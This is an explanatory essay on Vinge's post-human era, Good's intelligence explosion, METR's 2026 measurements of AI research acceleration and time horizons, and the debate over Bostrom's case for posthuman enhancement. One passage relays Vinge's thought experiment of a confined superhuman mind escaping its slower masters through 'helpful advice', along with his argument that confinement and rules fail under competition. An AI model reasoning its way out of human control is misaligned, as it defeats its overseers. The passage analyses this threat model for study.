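# The post-human epoch and the proposals for how humanity should engage with advanced AI

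## Vinge's 1993 essay and what a post-human era would be

A post-human era is a time in which beings other than present-day humans are the most capable on Earth and set the course of events. These beings might be machines, or they might be people or descendants of people, changed so much by technology that no present-day human could keep up with them. The idea is old in science fiction, and a few scientists have taken it seriously since the 1950s. It is now a practical matter because several companies are trying to build machines that outthink people and already use AI to speed up the work.

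The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a short essay for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that "within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence" and that the human era would end soon after. He subtitled the essay *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and he meant "survive" literally. Vinge (1944–2024) taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and then wrote full time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. The essay draws on both mathematics and fiction. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, and some of Vinge's evidence comes from novelists' difficulties.

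Several similar terms in this field have different meanings. A posthuman is a being whose central capacities, such as intelligence or length of healthy life, far exceed what any present human can reach. The hyphenated "post-human" describes only an era. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to move beyond present human limits. A transhumanist need not expect machines to become more intelligent than humans. Critical posthumanism is a school in the humanities that questions the idea of "the human" as separate from and above animals, machines and the environment. Its adherents need not expect a new kind of being to emerge.

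### Good's chain of machines

Vinge took the core of his argument from the statistician I. J. Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The usual word today is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" leave human intelligence far behind. Researchers now use the term recursive self-improvement for this process of AI systems building better AI systems.

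People usually quote only one paragraph of Good's paper. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, read the whole paper and was struck by its opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good seems to have feared that humanity would destroy itself without one. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century, which did not happen.

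Vinge accepted Good's reasoning but disagreed with his conclusion. Good had called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge thought such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

Good's reasoning has a gap that Vinge did not dwell on. Even if each machine can design a better one, whether an explosion follows depends on the size of the improvements, which might shrink. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 percent better, the next improvement is 2.5 percent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good said it would, but their ability levels off about 21 percent above that of the first machine.

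Nobody could measure that in 1965, but by late 2026 researchers could watch part of the chain, with people still in it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent part of the year inside the AI company Anthropic, studying how much AI speeds up the company's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the main finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning because, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also allowed more than one reading.

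Tom Davidson, who writes about how AI might speed up AI research, used the finding to test each link in Good's chain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, starts with a rise in capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which pools many benchmarks. Higher capability increases research labour, since the AI systems do more of the work and do it better. More labour increases total research effort, but only as far as labour can make up for scarce computing power, which experiments use in large amounts. More effort then raises capability by an amount that depends on how hard the next improvements are to find. Davidson asks whether this loop can keep accelerating with a fixed stock of computing power.

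He found much stronger evidence than he had expected for the link from capability to labour. His confidence in the link from labour to total effort rose only slightly. A doubling of speed without a shortage of computing power rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which he had seen economists endorse, but he had always thought it more plausible that the shortage would matter later. Many of the best new methods may also show their benefits only in very large training runs, in which case a fixed stock of chips would slow everything down. His confidence in the last link rose somewhat, because progress had taken less effort than he had thought. Overall, he now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he used to, and he thinks an explosion afterwards is more likely than he once believed but "far from inevitable". Good's chain of reasoning is therefore better supported than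 it was a year ago, though the evidence still doesn't justify his word "unquestionably".

### Four routes, and the limits of prediction

Vinge thought the change could come about in four ways. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman entity. The connection between computers and users might become so close that the users could reasonably be considered superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The first three rely on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his confidence about dates on that trend.

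Vinge acknowledged that his forecast was uncertain. At a workshop held by the computer company Thinking Machines in August 1992, participants disagreed about how much computing a brain does. Some thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of it. Most expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years. A few suspected that single neurons do far more than people assume, in which case the machines might be ten billion times too weak. If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, the Singularity might never come, and hardware performance would start to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. He was still considering such alternatives in 2005. *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, his notes for a lecture, includes a future in which hardware and software settle into an equilibrium, as well as the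 Singularity, which he calls the scenario "I've been peddling for a long time".

Vinge's argument that prediction fails beyond such a point begins with speed. Animals can solve problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to test changes on living creatures. Humans can simulate outcomes in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations even faster would break with the human past as sharply as humans broke with the animal past.

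Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different kind. The difference in kind matters more than the speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. A person trying to predict what a strongly superhuman mind will do is in the dog's position. Vinge thought writers of technically careful science fiction had met this problem first, because their job was to work out in detail what technology might lead to. More and more of them found an "opaque wall" across the future. They could once place the unknowable millions of years away, but now even stories about travel between the planets seemed to lie beyond the wall.

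If no human model holds beyond the Singularity, as Vinge claimed, then he had no basis for describing what lies there, yet he described networked minds that merge and split, possible extinction and possible immortality. A milder claim, that people cannot predict the details but may be able to predict something about the outcome, is easier to defend. A weak chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, since anyone who could would play equally well, but can predict quite safely who will win. That prediction depends on knowing what the stronger player is trying to achieve, and nobody knows this about the superhuman intelligences in Vinge's scenario.

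### Confinement and prohibition

Vinge then asked whether people could control such a mind, or decline to build it. He answered no to both questions, for different reasons.

The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge argued against physical barriers with a thought experiment in which a person is locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. If a master steps away for one minute, the prisoner experiences nearly two years in which to plan. Sooner or later, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The argument assumes only weak superhumanity, and it depends on the masters wanting the advice. A machine whose answers nobody reads would be far easier to confine, but there would be no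 reason to build it.

Vinge doubted that rules like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots would survive commercial competition. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition would then favour the more dangerous machine. The problem that such rules were meant to solve is now called alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Vinge gave no evidence for his guess that a safe machine must be markedly worse, and his objection does not show that alignment is impossible. If safe machines turned out to be only slightly worse, or if buyers preferred machines they could trust, the argument from competition would be much weaker.

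Vinge also cited competition as the reason prohibition would fail. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a law or custom against it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, and that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology follows its own course and society can only adjust, dispute the inference that competition makes the outcome certain.

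### The easier road

Vinge argued that nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity. But he observed that small things set off avalanches, and since people would set off this one, they might at least choose the starting conditions. He suggested paying more attention to what he called intelligence amplification, which meant raising human abilities through networks, interfaces and eventually direct links to the brain. He did not want less money for AI research, but he wanted people to see that the humbler work on networks and interfaces could also lead to the Singularity.

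Many of his proposals were modest, and some now seem quaint. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of a human and a computer, that artists and graphics programs work as partners, and that decision software take guidance from the user as well as give it. He also thought the internet deserved attention as a combined human and machine tool, and that it might bring on the Singularity before anything else on his list. His longer-term proposals included direct links to the brain. He noted that even a slow link, at 100 bits per second, would help stroke patients who otherwise had to pick words from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but it would require knowledge of the fine structure of vision that nobody had. He even proposed experiments that would give animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains were still forming.

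Vinge had hoped to recommend amplifying human intelligence as the safer path, but by the end of the essay he could not. He called amplification "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. On safety, he said only that the proposals might "give us more options". Amplifying individuals could create a "rather sinister elite", as one of his informal reviewers had pointed out. Vinge also argued that humans evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that grew from a human mind. His argument gives a reason to doubt an assumption common in later writing on enhancement, that a posthuman who used to be a person would be on our side.

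### The forecast in December 2026

The essay makes two dated predictions. The first is that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a deadline that passed in March 2023. Nobody had built such an intelligence by then, but whether the means existed depends on whether the methods of that time, scaled up and refined, turn out to be enough, which is still unknown. The second prediction is easier to check. Charles Platt had complained to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making this sort of claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and four years of the range remain.

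The most widely shared yardstick for how near a post-human era might be is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works, and AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

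That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements and added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If that pace held until the end of 2030, the horizon would be well over a hundred working years, which helps explain why so many people now take Vinge's window seriously. The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling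 time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

All of this concerns work with checkable answers. Newsroom America (2026) reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that METR also tried tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the staff judged none of the designs useful. The designs had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch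 sets for its employees.

The gap looks wider still inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. He used a stricter horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. As Faisal reports the numbers, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine hours and six hours. Part of the difference is expected, because METR itself warns that its tasks are much cleaner than real jobs and that its horizon is closer to what a new hire could do than to what someone who knows the project could do. A horizon of a work week therefore does not mean that AI can do a week of someone's own job.

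Vinge's test was whether greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, and AI research is the obvious place to apply it. METR had early access to Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, and concluded in its 2026 evaluation that the model probably could not fully automate that research. So the event Vinge described has not happened. People still choose the questions and judge the results, while AI does a large and growing share of the work in between. A good part of this progress has come through AI itself, the route Vinge thought harder. But researchers and AI systems together produced the doubled pace at Anthropic, which is close to what he meant by a human and computer team, so the two routes may be harder to tell apart than he supposed.

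Many experts expect a longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey about artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their useful desk tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave 2047. This milestone is lower than Vinge's in that the system need not beat everyone, but higher in that it must succeed in every such occupation and at a limited price.

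These dates may be too late. The same panel also forecast the longest 80 percent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, and the experts' median was 3.4 hours. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes in May, before the survey had closed. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that they were generally too slow. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and AI experts by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. jefftk reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has an earlier date and expects an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. Underestimating the next year's progress does not prove that someone is wrong about the next twenty-five years, especially where judgment is in short supply, but it does make the 2050 forecast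 weak grounds for concluding that Vinge's window has closed.

Even superhuman machines might not bring about a post-human era. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Quiggin (2026) points to how demand for computing responds to falling prices. If demand grows more than in proportion to the fall in price, computing takes up an ever larger share of the economy. For decades the response has been close to proportional, and the share has stayed roughly constant. If this pattern continues, AI might transform coding and mathematics but leave most other fields much as they were. Quiggin currently finds this outcome somewhat more plausible, but says no one can tell for sure.

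### Three claims that run together

Vinge's essay makes three claims that most writing about a post-human era fails to separate: that the change will happen, that it would be good, and that a particular course of action follows. Each needs a different kind of support. Trends and measurements can help show whether the change is coming, but not whether anyone should want it. jefftk, who calls the present race irresponsible and has joined protests against it, thinks the change is near and dreadful, while someone else could think it would be splendid but is centuries away. A forecast and a value judgment also don't justify a plan without a further premise, that the plan would change the outcome. The later arguments, from the case for human enhancement to those in the 2026 dispute over handing control to AI, depend on the same three claims and seldom support them equally well.

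Vinge was surest that the change would come, and he described both a bad and a good outcome. In the bad one, humanity dies out or, perhaps worse, minds about as capable as ours survive as components in larger systems, each so single-mindedly devoted to its task that we would treat the devotion as an illness. In the good one, humans become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are get kind treatment, and death is optional. But he saw problems even there. A mind that never grows would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, and a mind that does grow may end up with little sympathy for the person it once was. He concluded that once minds can copy and merge parts of themselves, the new era is "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil", because that frame assumes separate and lasting selves. It is strange to end there after calling extinction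 a possibility, because people alive now are separate selves and can reasonably object to dying, whatever ethics their successors adopt.

Vinge was certain that rivalry would bring about the Singularity whatever anyone decided, which left little room for advice about what to do. He made room by treating its arrival as fixed but its character as open. This position is coherent, but it demands a lot of the people who set the Singularity in motion. They must steer something whose results, by his own account, they cannot foresee, and Vinge admitted that it may not be clear "what the right guiding nudge really is".

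## Becoming posthuman: Bostrom's case for enhancement and the replies

Vinge hoped that people might become the superhuman minds of the new era, but he gave little argument that this would be good for them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford University, argued in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people alive today. Sorgner, in *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, counts the desirability of becoming posthuman as a key premise of transhumanism, so much of the movement's case depends on whether Bostrom is right.

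Bostrom sorted the possible objections into levels. Critics may say that nobody can make posthumans, that the attempt would be too risky or expensive, or that the results would be bad for society. They may also say that posthuman lives would be worse than human ones, or that such lives might be fine for others but could not benefit us. Bostrom answered only the last two objections, so a reader could accept his whole paper and still oppose every available enhancement as too dangerous.

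### Three capacities

In his definition of a posthuman, Bostrom named three central capacities that could far exceed what people can now reach without new technology. The first is healthspan, the ability to stay healthy, active and productive. The second is cognition, which includes memory and reasoning but also the appreciation of music or humour. The third is emotion, the ability to enjoy life and respond appropriately to events and other people.

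Under Bostrom's definition, a single posthuman capacity is enough to make someone posthuman. Someone who stayed as vigorous as a thirty-year-old until the age of 300, and was ordinary in every other way, would qualify. The Frenchwoman Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, did not, partly because she had lost much of her vigour long before she died. The definition does not depend on species or machinery, and Bostrom allowed that a posthuman might still be human in a broad sense.

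Bostrom's claims are modest. He granted that some posthuman lives would be wretched, as some human lives are, and that some people might have good reasons to stay as they are. He also assumed a society adapted to its posthuman members, roughly as ours is adapted to us, but he did not predict that one would exist.

### What better-informed people would want

To support the claims, Bostrom drew on a theory of value associated with the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, something is valuable for a person if that person would value it when perfectly rational, perfectly well informed and perfectly acquainted with it. Because nobody meets that standard, Bostrom looked for the people who come closest and asked whether they want more of each capacity.

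For healthspan, Bostrom cited evidence that people near the end of a long life mostly want more of it, even when they are ill. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 percent would not give up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. He trusted this study more than a survey in which only 27 percent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 percent said that reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no smoking or alcohol. Oddly, adding restrictions made a long life more popular, and Bostrom suspected that people answer the first question with whatever attitude seems respectable.

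The evidence on cognition is thinner. Bostrom had the impression that gifted people are at least as eager as others to improve their abilities, which would suggest that improvement remains beneficial even at the top of the human range. He called this anecdotal and noted that people may have become gifted because they cared so much about their abilities. On emotion, he suggested that we may all be like young children, who cannot understand why adults make such a fuss about romantic love, when it comes to feelings that our brains cannot produce.

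All this evidence comes from within the human range, so Bostrom used a story to extend it further. A tribe lives in a deep valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and suggests that so large a region probably holds great riches. In the same way, the range of possible posthuman lives is far larger than the range of human ones, and it would be surprising if all the best lives were in the small part we know. That seems right, but the larger region probably also holds worse dangers than the valley does. The story gives the tribe a good reason to send scouts but a weaker one to move everyone, particularly if nobody can come back. Bostrom said only that his argument makes his conclusion plausible, and that new information could defeat it.

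### The reversal test

Many people feel that making humans cleverer would turn out badly, even with a perfectly safe method. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that this feeling often comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cited a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Each group could choose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of the group with the reliable supply preferred to keep what they had, as did 58 percent of the group with the unreliable supply. Fewer than 6 percent of either group chose what the other had.

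Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a check for the same bias in ethics. When someone thinks that raising a quantity such as intelligence would be bad overall, the check is to ask whether lowering it would also be bad. Someone who says yes believes that the present level is a local optimum, where any small change would make things worse. Most points on a curve are not local optima, so that person needs to explain why the present level is one.

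Sometimes there is a good explanation. Natural selection has probably kept the human heart close to the best size for the body. Bostrom and Ord thought intelligence was different, because larger brains used to be a problem when food was scarce and births were dangerous, and modern life has greatly reduced both problems. Another explanation is that making the change might itself cause difficulties, as when a country replaces all its units of measurement. Bostrom and Ord devised a stronger version of the test to answer that objection.

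Suppose everyone scores 100 on some measure of intelligence. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will lower every score by five points. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that permanently adds five. Surely people should take it, which would keep them at 100. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and scores will drift up to 105. Almost nobody would say the authorities should add fresh poison to keep everyone at 100. So 105 must be better than 100, even counting the trouble of adjusting to it, and a population that was never poisoned would have the same reason to take the therapy.

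One could object that people refuse to poison the water because poisoning is wrong regardless of the consequences. Bostrom and Ord were asking only about consequences, so the objection does not affect their conclusion, though it may partly explain why the example is persuasive. The size of the change is a more serious limit. They conceded in a footnote that the verdict is less definite for very large changes, because a long stretch of the curve is more likely than a short one to contain a peak. The test is good evidence that a small rise in intelligence would be an improvement, but a rise of five points would not make anyone posthuman, and the test leaves open how far the improvement continues.

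### Agar's reply

The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar accepts small improvements but rejects large ones. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued against radical enhancement, which his article *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010) defines as raising human abilities to levels that greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) explains that Agar does not object to a treatment that would let an ordinary person run like an elite athlete. He objects to abilities that dramatically exceed Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed or Jeanne Calment's lifespan.

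Agar's main idea is species-relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. The philosopher John Danaher set out the argument in a blog post, *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011). Its premises are that people should promote or honour their own values and that radical enhancement may create beings who are not human. The lives of those beings may therefore lack value for us, so the conclusion is that we should not pursue radical enhancement. Danaher noted that the argument depends heavily on the border between species. If posthuman lives lack value only from a human point of view, a transhumanist can ask why we should not change our point of view.

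The border between human and posthuman is a weak basis for objecting to enhancement. Agar uses the biological definition of a species as a population whose members can interbreed, and he thinks radical enhancement would probably create barriers to breeding. Blackford replies that people who did not age could still marry and have children with people who did. Many of Agar's worries also have nothing to do with species. For instance, he fears that people who expected to live for many centuries would be terrified of accidents because they would have so much more to lose. If he is right, this would be just as bad for long-lived people who remained fully human.

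Blackford thinks Agar's case depends mostly on a different idea, that some changes alter the standards by which a person judges them. Someone who undergoes radical enhancement might be delighted with a result they would have hated beforehand, so their delight is poor evidence that they chose well. This is awkward for Bostrom, who relies on the judgment of people with experience. He noted that many able-bodied people believe life would not be worth living if they were paraplegic, while most paraplegic people find that it is. He took this to show that experience makes people better judges, and in this case it surely does. But he also noted that people adapt to their condition. Adaptation might explain a posthuman's contentment as well as our own, so neither is much evidence of which condition is better.

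Bostrom's best answer rests on our own values rather than on what posthumans would say. He gave it in *Hughes, Bostrom Respond to Agar in Hastings Center Report* (2007), a pair of letters replying to an earlier article by Agar. He agreed that we have no general reason to adopt the values of posthumans, any more than those of dogs. But he argued that if we look carefully at our own values, we find some that we could realise fully only with posthuman capacities. Agar had mentioned eliminating horrible diseases as a universal value. Avoiding cancer is still desirable at seventy, and Bostrom estimated that if lethal diseases disappeared while other causes of death stayed the same, life expectancy would rise to about a thousand years.

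This reply works better for healthspan, where it uses a human standard as Agar does, than for cognition. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, sided with Agar against Bostrom's expectation that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics, remarking that few humans take much pleasure in picking lice out of each other's hair, as chimpanzees do. Bostrom had argued in the 2008 paper that a person who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg may still love folk songs. That is true, but learning to appreciate Schoenberg doesn't give a person a different kind of brain, as becoming posthuman might.

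### Gradual change and personal identity

Even if posthuman lives are good by human standards, a person might not survive the change. Bostrom imagined an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, turning into the composer Joseph Haydn. Haydn may have had the better life, but if Bloggs had to lose his memories, aims and personality to get it, he would no longer exist.

Bostrom argued that someone could become posthuman and still be the same person, and he listed conditions under which this would be clearest. The change would happen slowly and add abilities without removing old ones, which the person would still use from time to time. They would choose each step freely and competently. They would keep their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and the change would make sense as part of their life story.

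Bostrom also compared becoming posthuman to growing up. An adult differs enormously from the infant they once were. If identity is defined loosely enough that the infant survived this change, a person could also survive becoming posthuman. If it is defined so strictly that the infant did not survive, then losing identity in that sense need not be bad, since nobody thinks it a misfortune for a child to grow up. He concluded that, either way, identity gives no special reason to stop at the human level.

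This argument is strong against anyone who thinks that change in itself destroys a person, but weaker against Agar, because a child grows into a life that millions of people already lead. Blackford makes this point using a distinction from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A medical student who aspires to be a doctor has met doctors, whereas someone who undergoes radical enhancement today would be more like a young traveller who sets off to "find herself", because no one could tell them what radically enhanced life is like. Blackford, who is sympathetic to enhancement, concludes that people should try moderate enhancement before radical enhancement, pausing along the way to take stock and decide whether to continue.

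That is sensible advice, and it changes the question from whether to become posthuman to whether to take the next step. But Bostrom's requirement that people choose each step freely is hard to meet if, as Vinge expected, competition drives the whole process. If most surgeons or programmers improved their memories, those who declined might lose their jobs, so they would have little real choice even if no one forced them.

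### Fukuyama and equal dignity

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried less about the person who is enhanced than about everyone else. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked several writers to name the world's most dangerous idea, and Fukuyama chose transhumanism. He argued that liberal societies give people equal rights because they believe everyone shares a human essence that matters more than differences in colour, beauty or intelligence. He thought that people who changed that essence might claim greater rights than those who had not, and that equality might be the first thing lost.

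Bostrom (2005), in *In defense of posthuman dignity*, placed Fukuyama among the "bioconservatives", who generally oppose using technology to modify human nature. Bostrom replied that dignity need not belong to humans alone. Societies have repeatedly extended equal standing to people they once excluded, and they could extend it to posthumans. The sociologist James Hughes, a transhumanist who wrote the other letter of 2007, argued similarly that equal citizenship does not depend on biological sameness. If only the rich could afford enhancement, he wanted governments to widen access, as they have with literacy.

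These replies show that people could respect posthumans as equals, but Fukuyama feared that posthumans would not respect people in return. Bronstein, summarising Agar, writes that the gap in ability might resemble the one between humans and chimpanzees, and that beings with centuries of life to protect would have a motive to test their medicines on ordinary people. She adds that people who cannot get treatment for malaria today would hardly be offered a choice about enhancement.

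Gradual change helps Bostrom explain how a person could become posthuman and remain the same person, but it doesn't protect people who remain unenhanced. Ten small steps that only some people take produce the same gap as one large step. The gap stays small only if nearly everyone can enhance at about the same pace, which depends on prices and laws. Equal rights have survived large differences in intelligence before, which is some evidence that they could survive enhancement, but those differences have all been within the human range.

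### The Catholic objection

In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. They objected to treating intelligence as the ability to perform tasks and described it as a faculty of the whole person, who has a body and lives in relation to others and to God. On that view, Bostrom's list of capacities that technology can enhance one at a time leaves out much of what a person is. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV (2026) issued *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (one of the most authoritative kinds of papal letter) on protecting the human person in the time of AI. Massaro (2026), in *A.I. and the human person*, describes the pope's judgments about AI's promises and risks as measured.

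Theologians who advise the Vatican dealt with transhumanism most directly, in the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026). They start from the fact that humans know they are finite. People can treat their limits as final, flee from them into a "fictitious infinity", try to come to terms with them, or live with the tension in the hope of fulfilment received as a gift. The commission recommends the last and thinks transhumanists choose to flee. It calls their quest for immortality through technology "both naive and arrogant". It judges critical posthumanism separately, as a form of escapism that begins by devaluing the human. Mares (2026) reports its warning that people who put total trust in technology may replace the living God with a "virtual God".

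Bostrom had noticed that many believers already look forward to a radical transformation after death and expect it to be very good for them. The commission would agree, and its conclusion even speaks of "divinisation", but it rejects the idea that people could bring the transformation about themselves. This objection will seem weak to someone who does not believe in God. Bostrom also considered a secular version of it, that wanting to overcome one's limits shows a failure to accept life as a gift. He replied that the motive for wanting something does not determine whether it would be good to have.

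The commission's other complaint, which doesn't depend on theology, is that people who dream of enhancement take an individualistic view of human life and trust science alone to fulfill their hopes. In practice, it says, the market and the pursuit of profit often determine what happens to people. This is close to Fukuyama's worry, and Bostrom's paper doesn't answer it because he set social consequences aside. The charge of naivety fits him less well. He never claimed that progress would be good by default, and the commission itself warns against resigning ourselves to every limitation.

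### Precaution and its opposite

Nobody knows how radical enhancement would turn out, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Agar places it on enhancement's defenders. According to Bronstein, he wants them to show that their favoured outcomes are "not only possible but also very probable". He appeals to the precautionary principle, familiar from environmental policy, which says roughly that a chance of a very bad outcome can justify preventive action before anyone has proved that the harm will occur.

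Danaher, following the philosopher Neil Manson, points out that the precautionary principle is incomplete until someone specifies what counts as serious damage, how strong the evidence linking an activity to that damage must be, and what the remedy is. A demanding version might ban anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, while a mild one might require more research when there is good evidence of serious harm. Agar needs a version strong enough to rule out radical enhancement, but one that is too strong will also rule out refusing enhancement. Bostrom and Ord argued that more intelligent people might be better at stopping pandemics and at noticing dangers that nobody has yet understood, so staying as we are also risks disaster.

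Max More, one of the founders of modern transhumanism, first published his proactionary principle in 2004 as an alternative to the precautionary principle. It treats the freedom to innovate as the default, so people who want to restrict a technology must show that the restriction does more good than harm, counting the benefits it would prevent. More wanted decision-makers to judge risks by the best available science instead of public alarm, to give priority to likely and serious harms over remote ones, and to keep their measures proportionate.

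In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), the sociologist Steve Fuller and the lawyer Veronika Lipińska turned More's default into something closer to a duty. They hold that taking large risks to surpass ourselves is central to being human. They also draw on the religious idea that humans, made in the image of God, ought to take up godlike powers, which is almost the opposite of what the Theological Commission concludes from the same verse of Genesis. They want the state to encourage people to experiment on themselves and to compensate those who are harmed, because everyone learns from the failures. They also want to rehabilitate parts of eugenics.

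More is right that restrictions deprive people of benefits, and that this is easy to miss because those people never find out what they lost. His default works best when mistakes are small and people can correct them. A failed drug trial is terrible for the volunteers, but the harm is limited to them and doctors learn from it. Fuller and Lipińska's scheme depends even more on mistakes being limited, because people must survive them to pay the compensation and learn from what went wrong. Agar's side is stronger when a change is irreversible or affects people who never volunteered.

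### Keeping up by merging

In recent years AI has added a new motive for enhancement. Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has argued that people must merge with machines or be left behind, and that the main obstacle is the slow connection between the two. On this view, enhancement is mainly a way for people to stay in control rather than to improve their lives.

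Brain implants can already help some paralysed people communicate and control computers. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech to motor neurone disease could produce 62 words a minute by trying to speak, while electrodes recorded her brain activity and software turned it into text. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, the software got about one word in four wrong. A year later Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to under 3 percent for a man with the same disease, at about 32 words a minute in conversation. Neuralink's device has 1,024 electrodes, and its first user moved a computer cursor at about 8 bits per second. By January 2026 the company reported having 21 people in its trials.

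These rates are still below what a healthy person manages without surgery, since ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so 62 words a minute comes to about 5 bits per second. In 1993, Vinge considered 100 bits per second a slow link.

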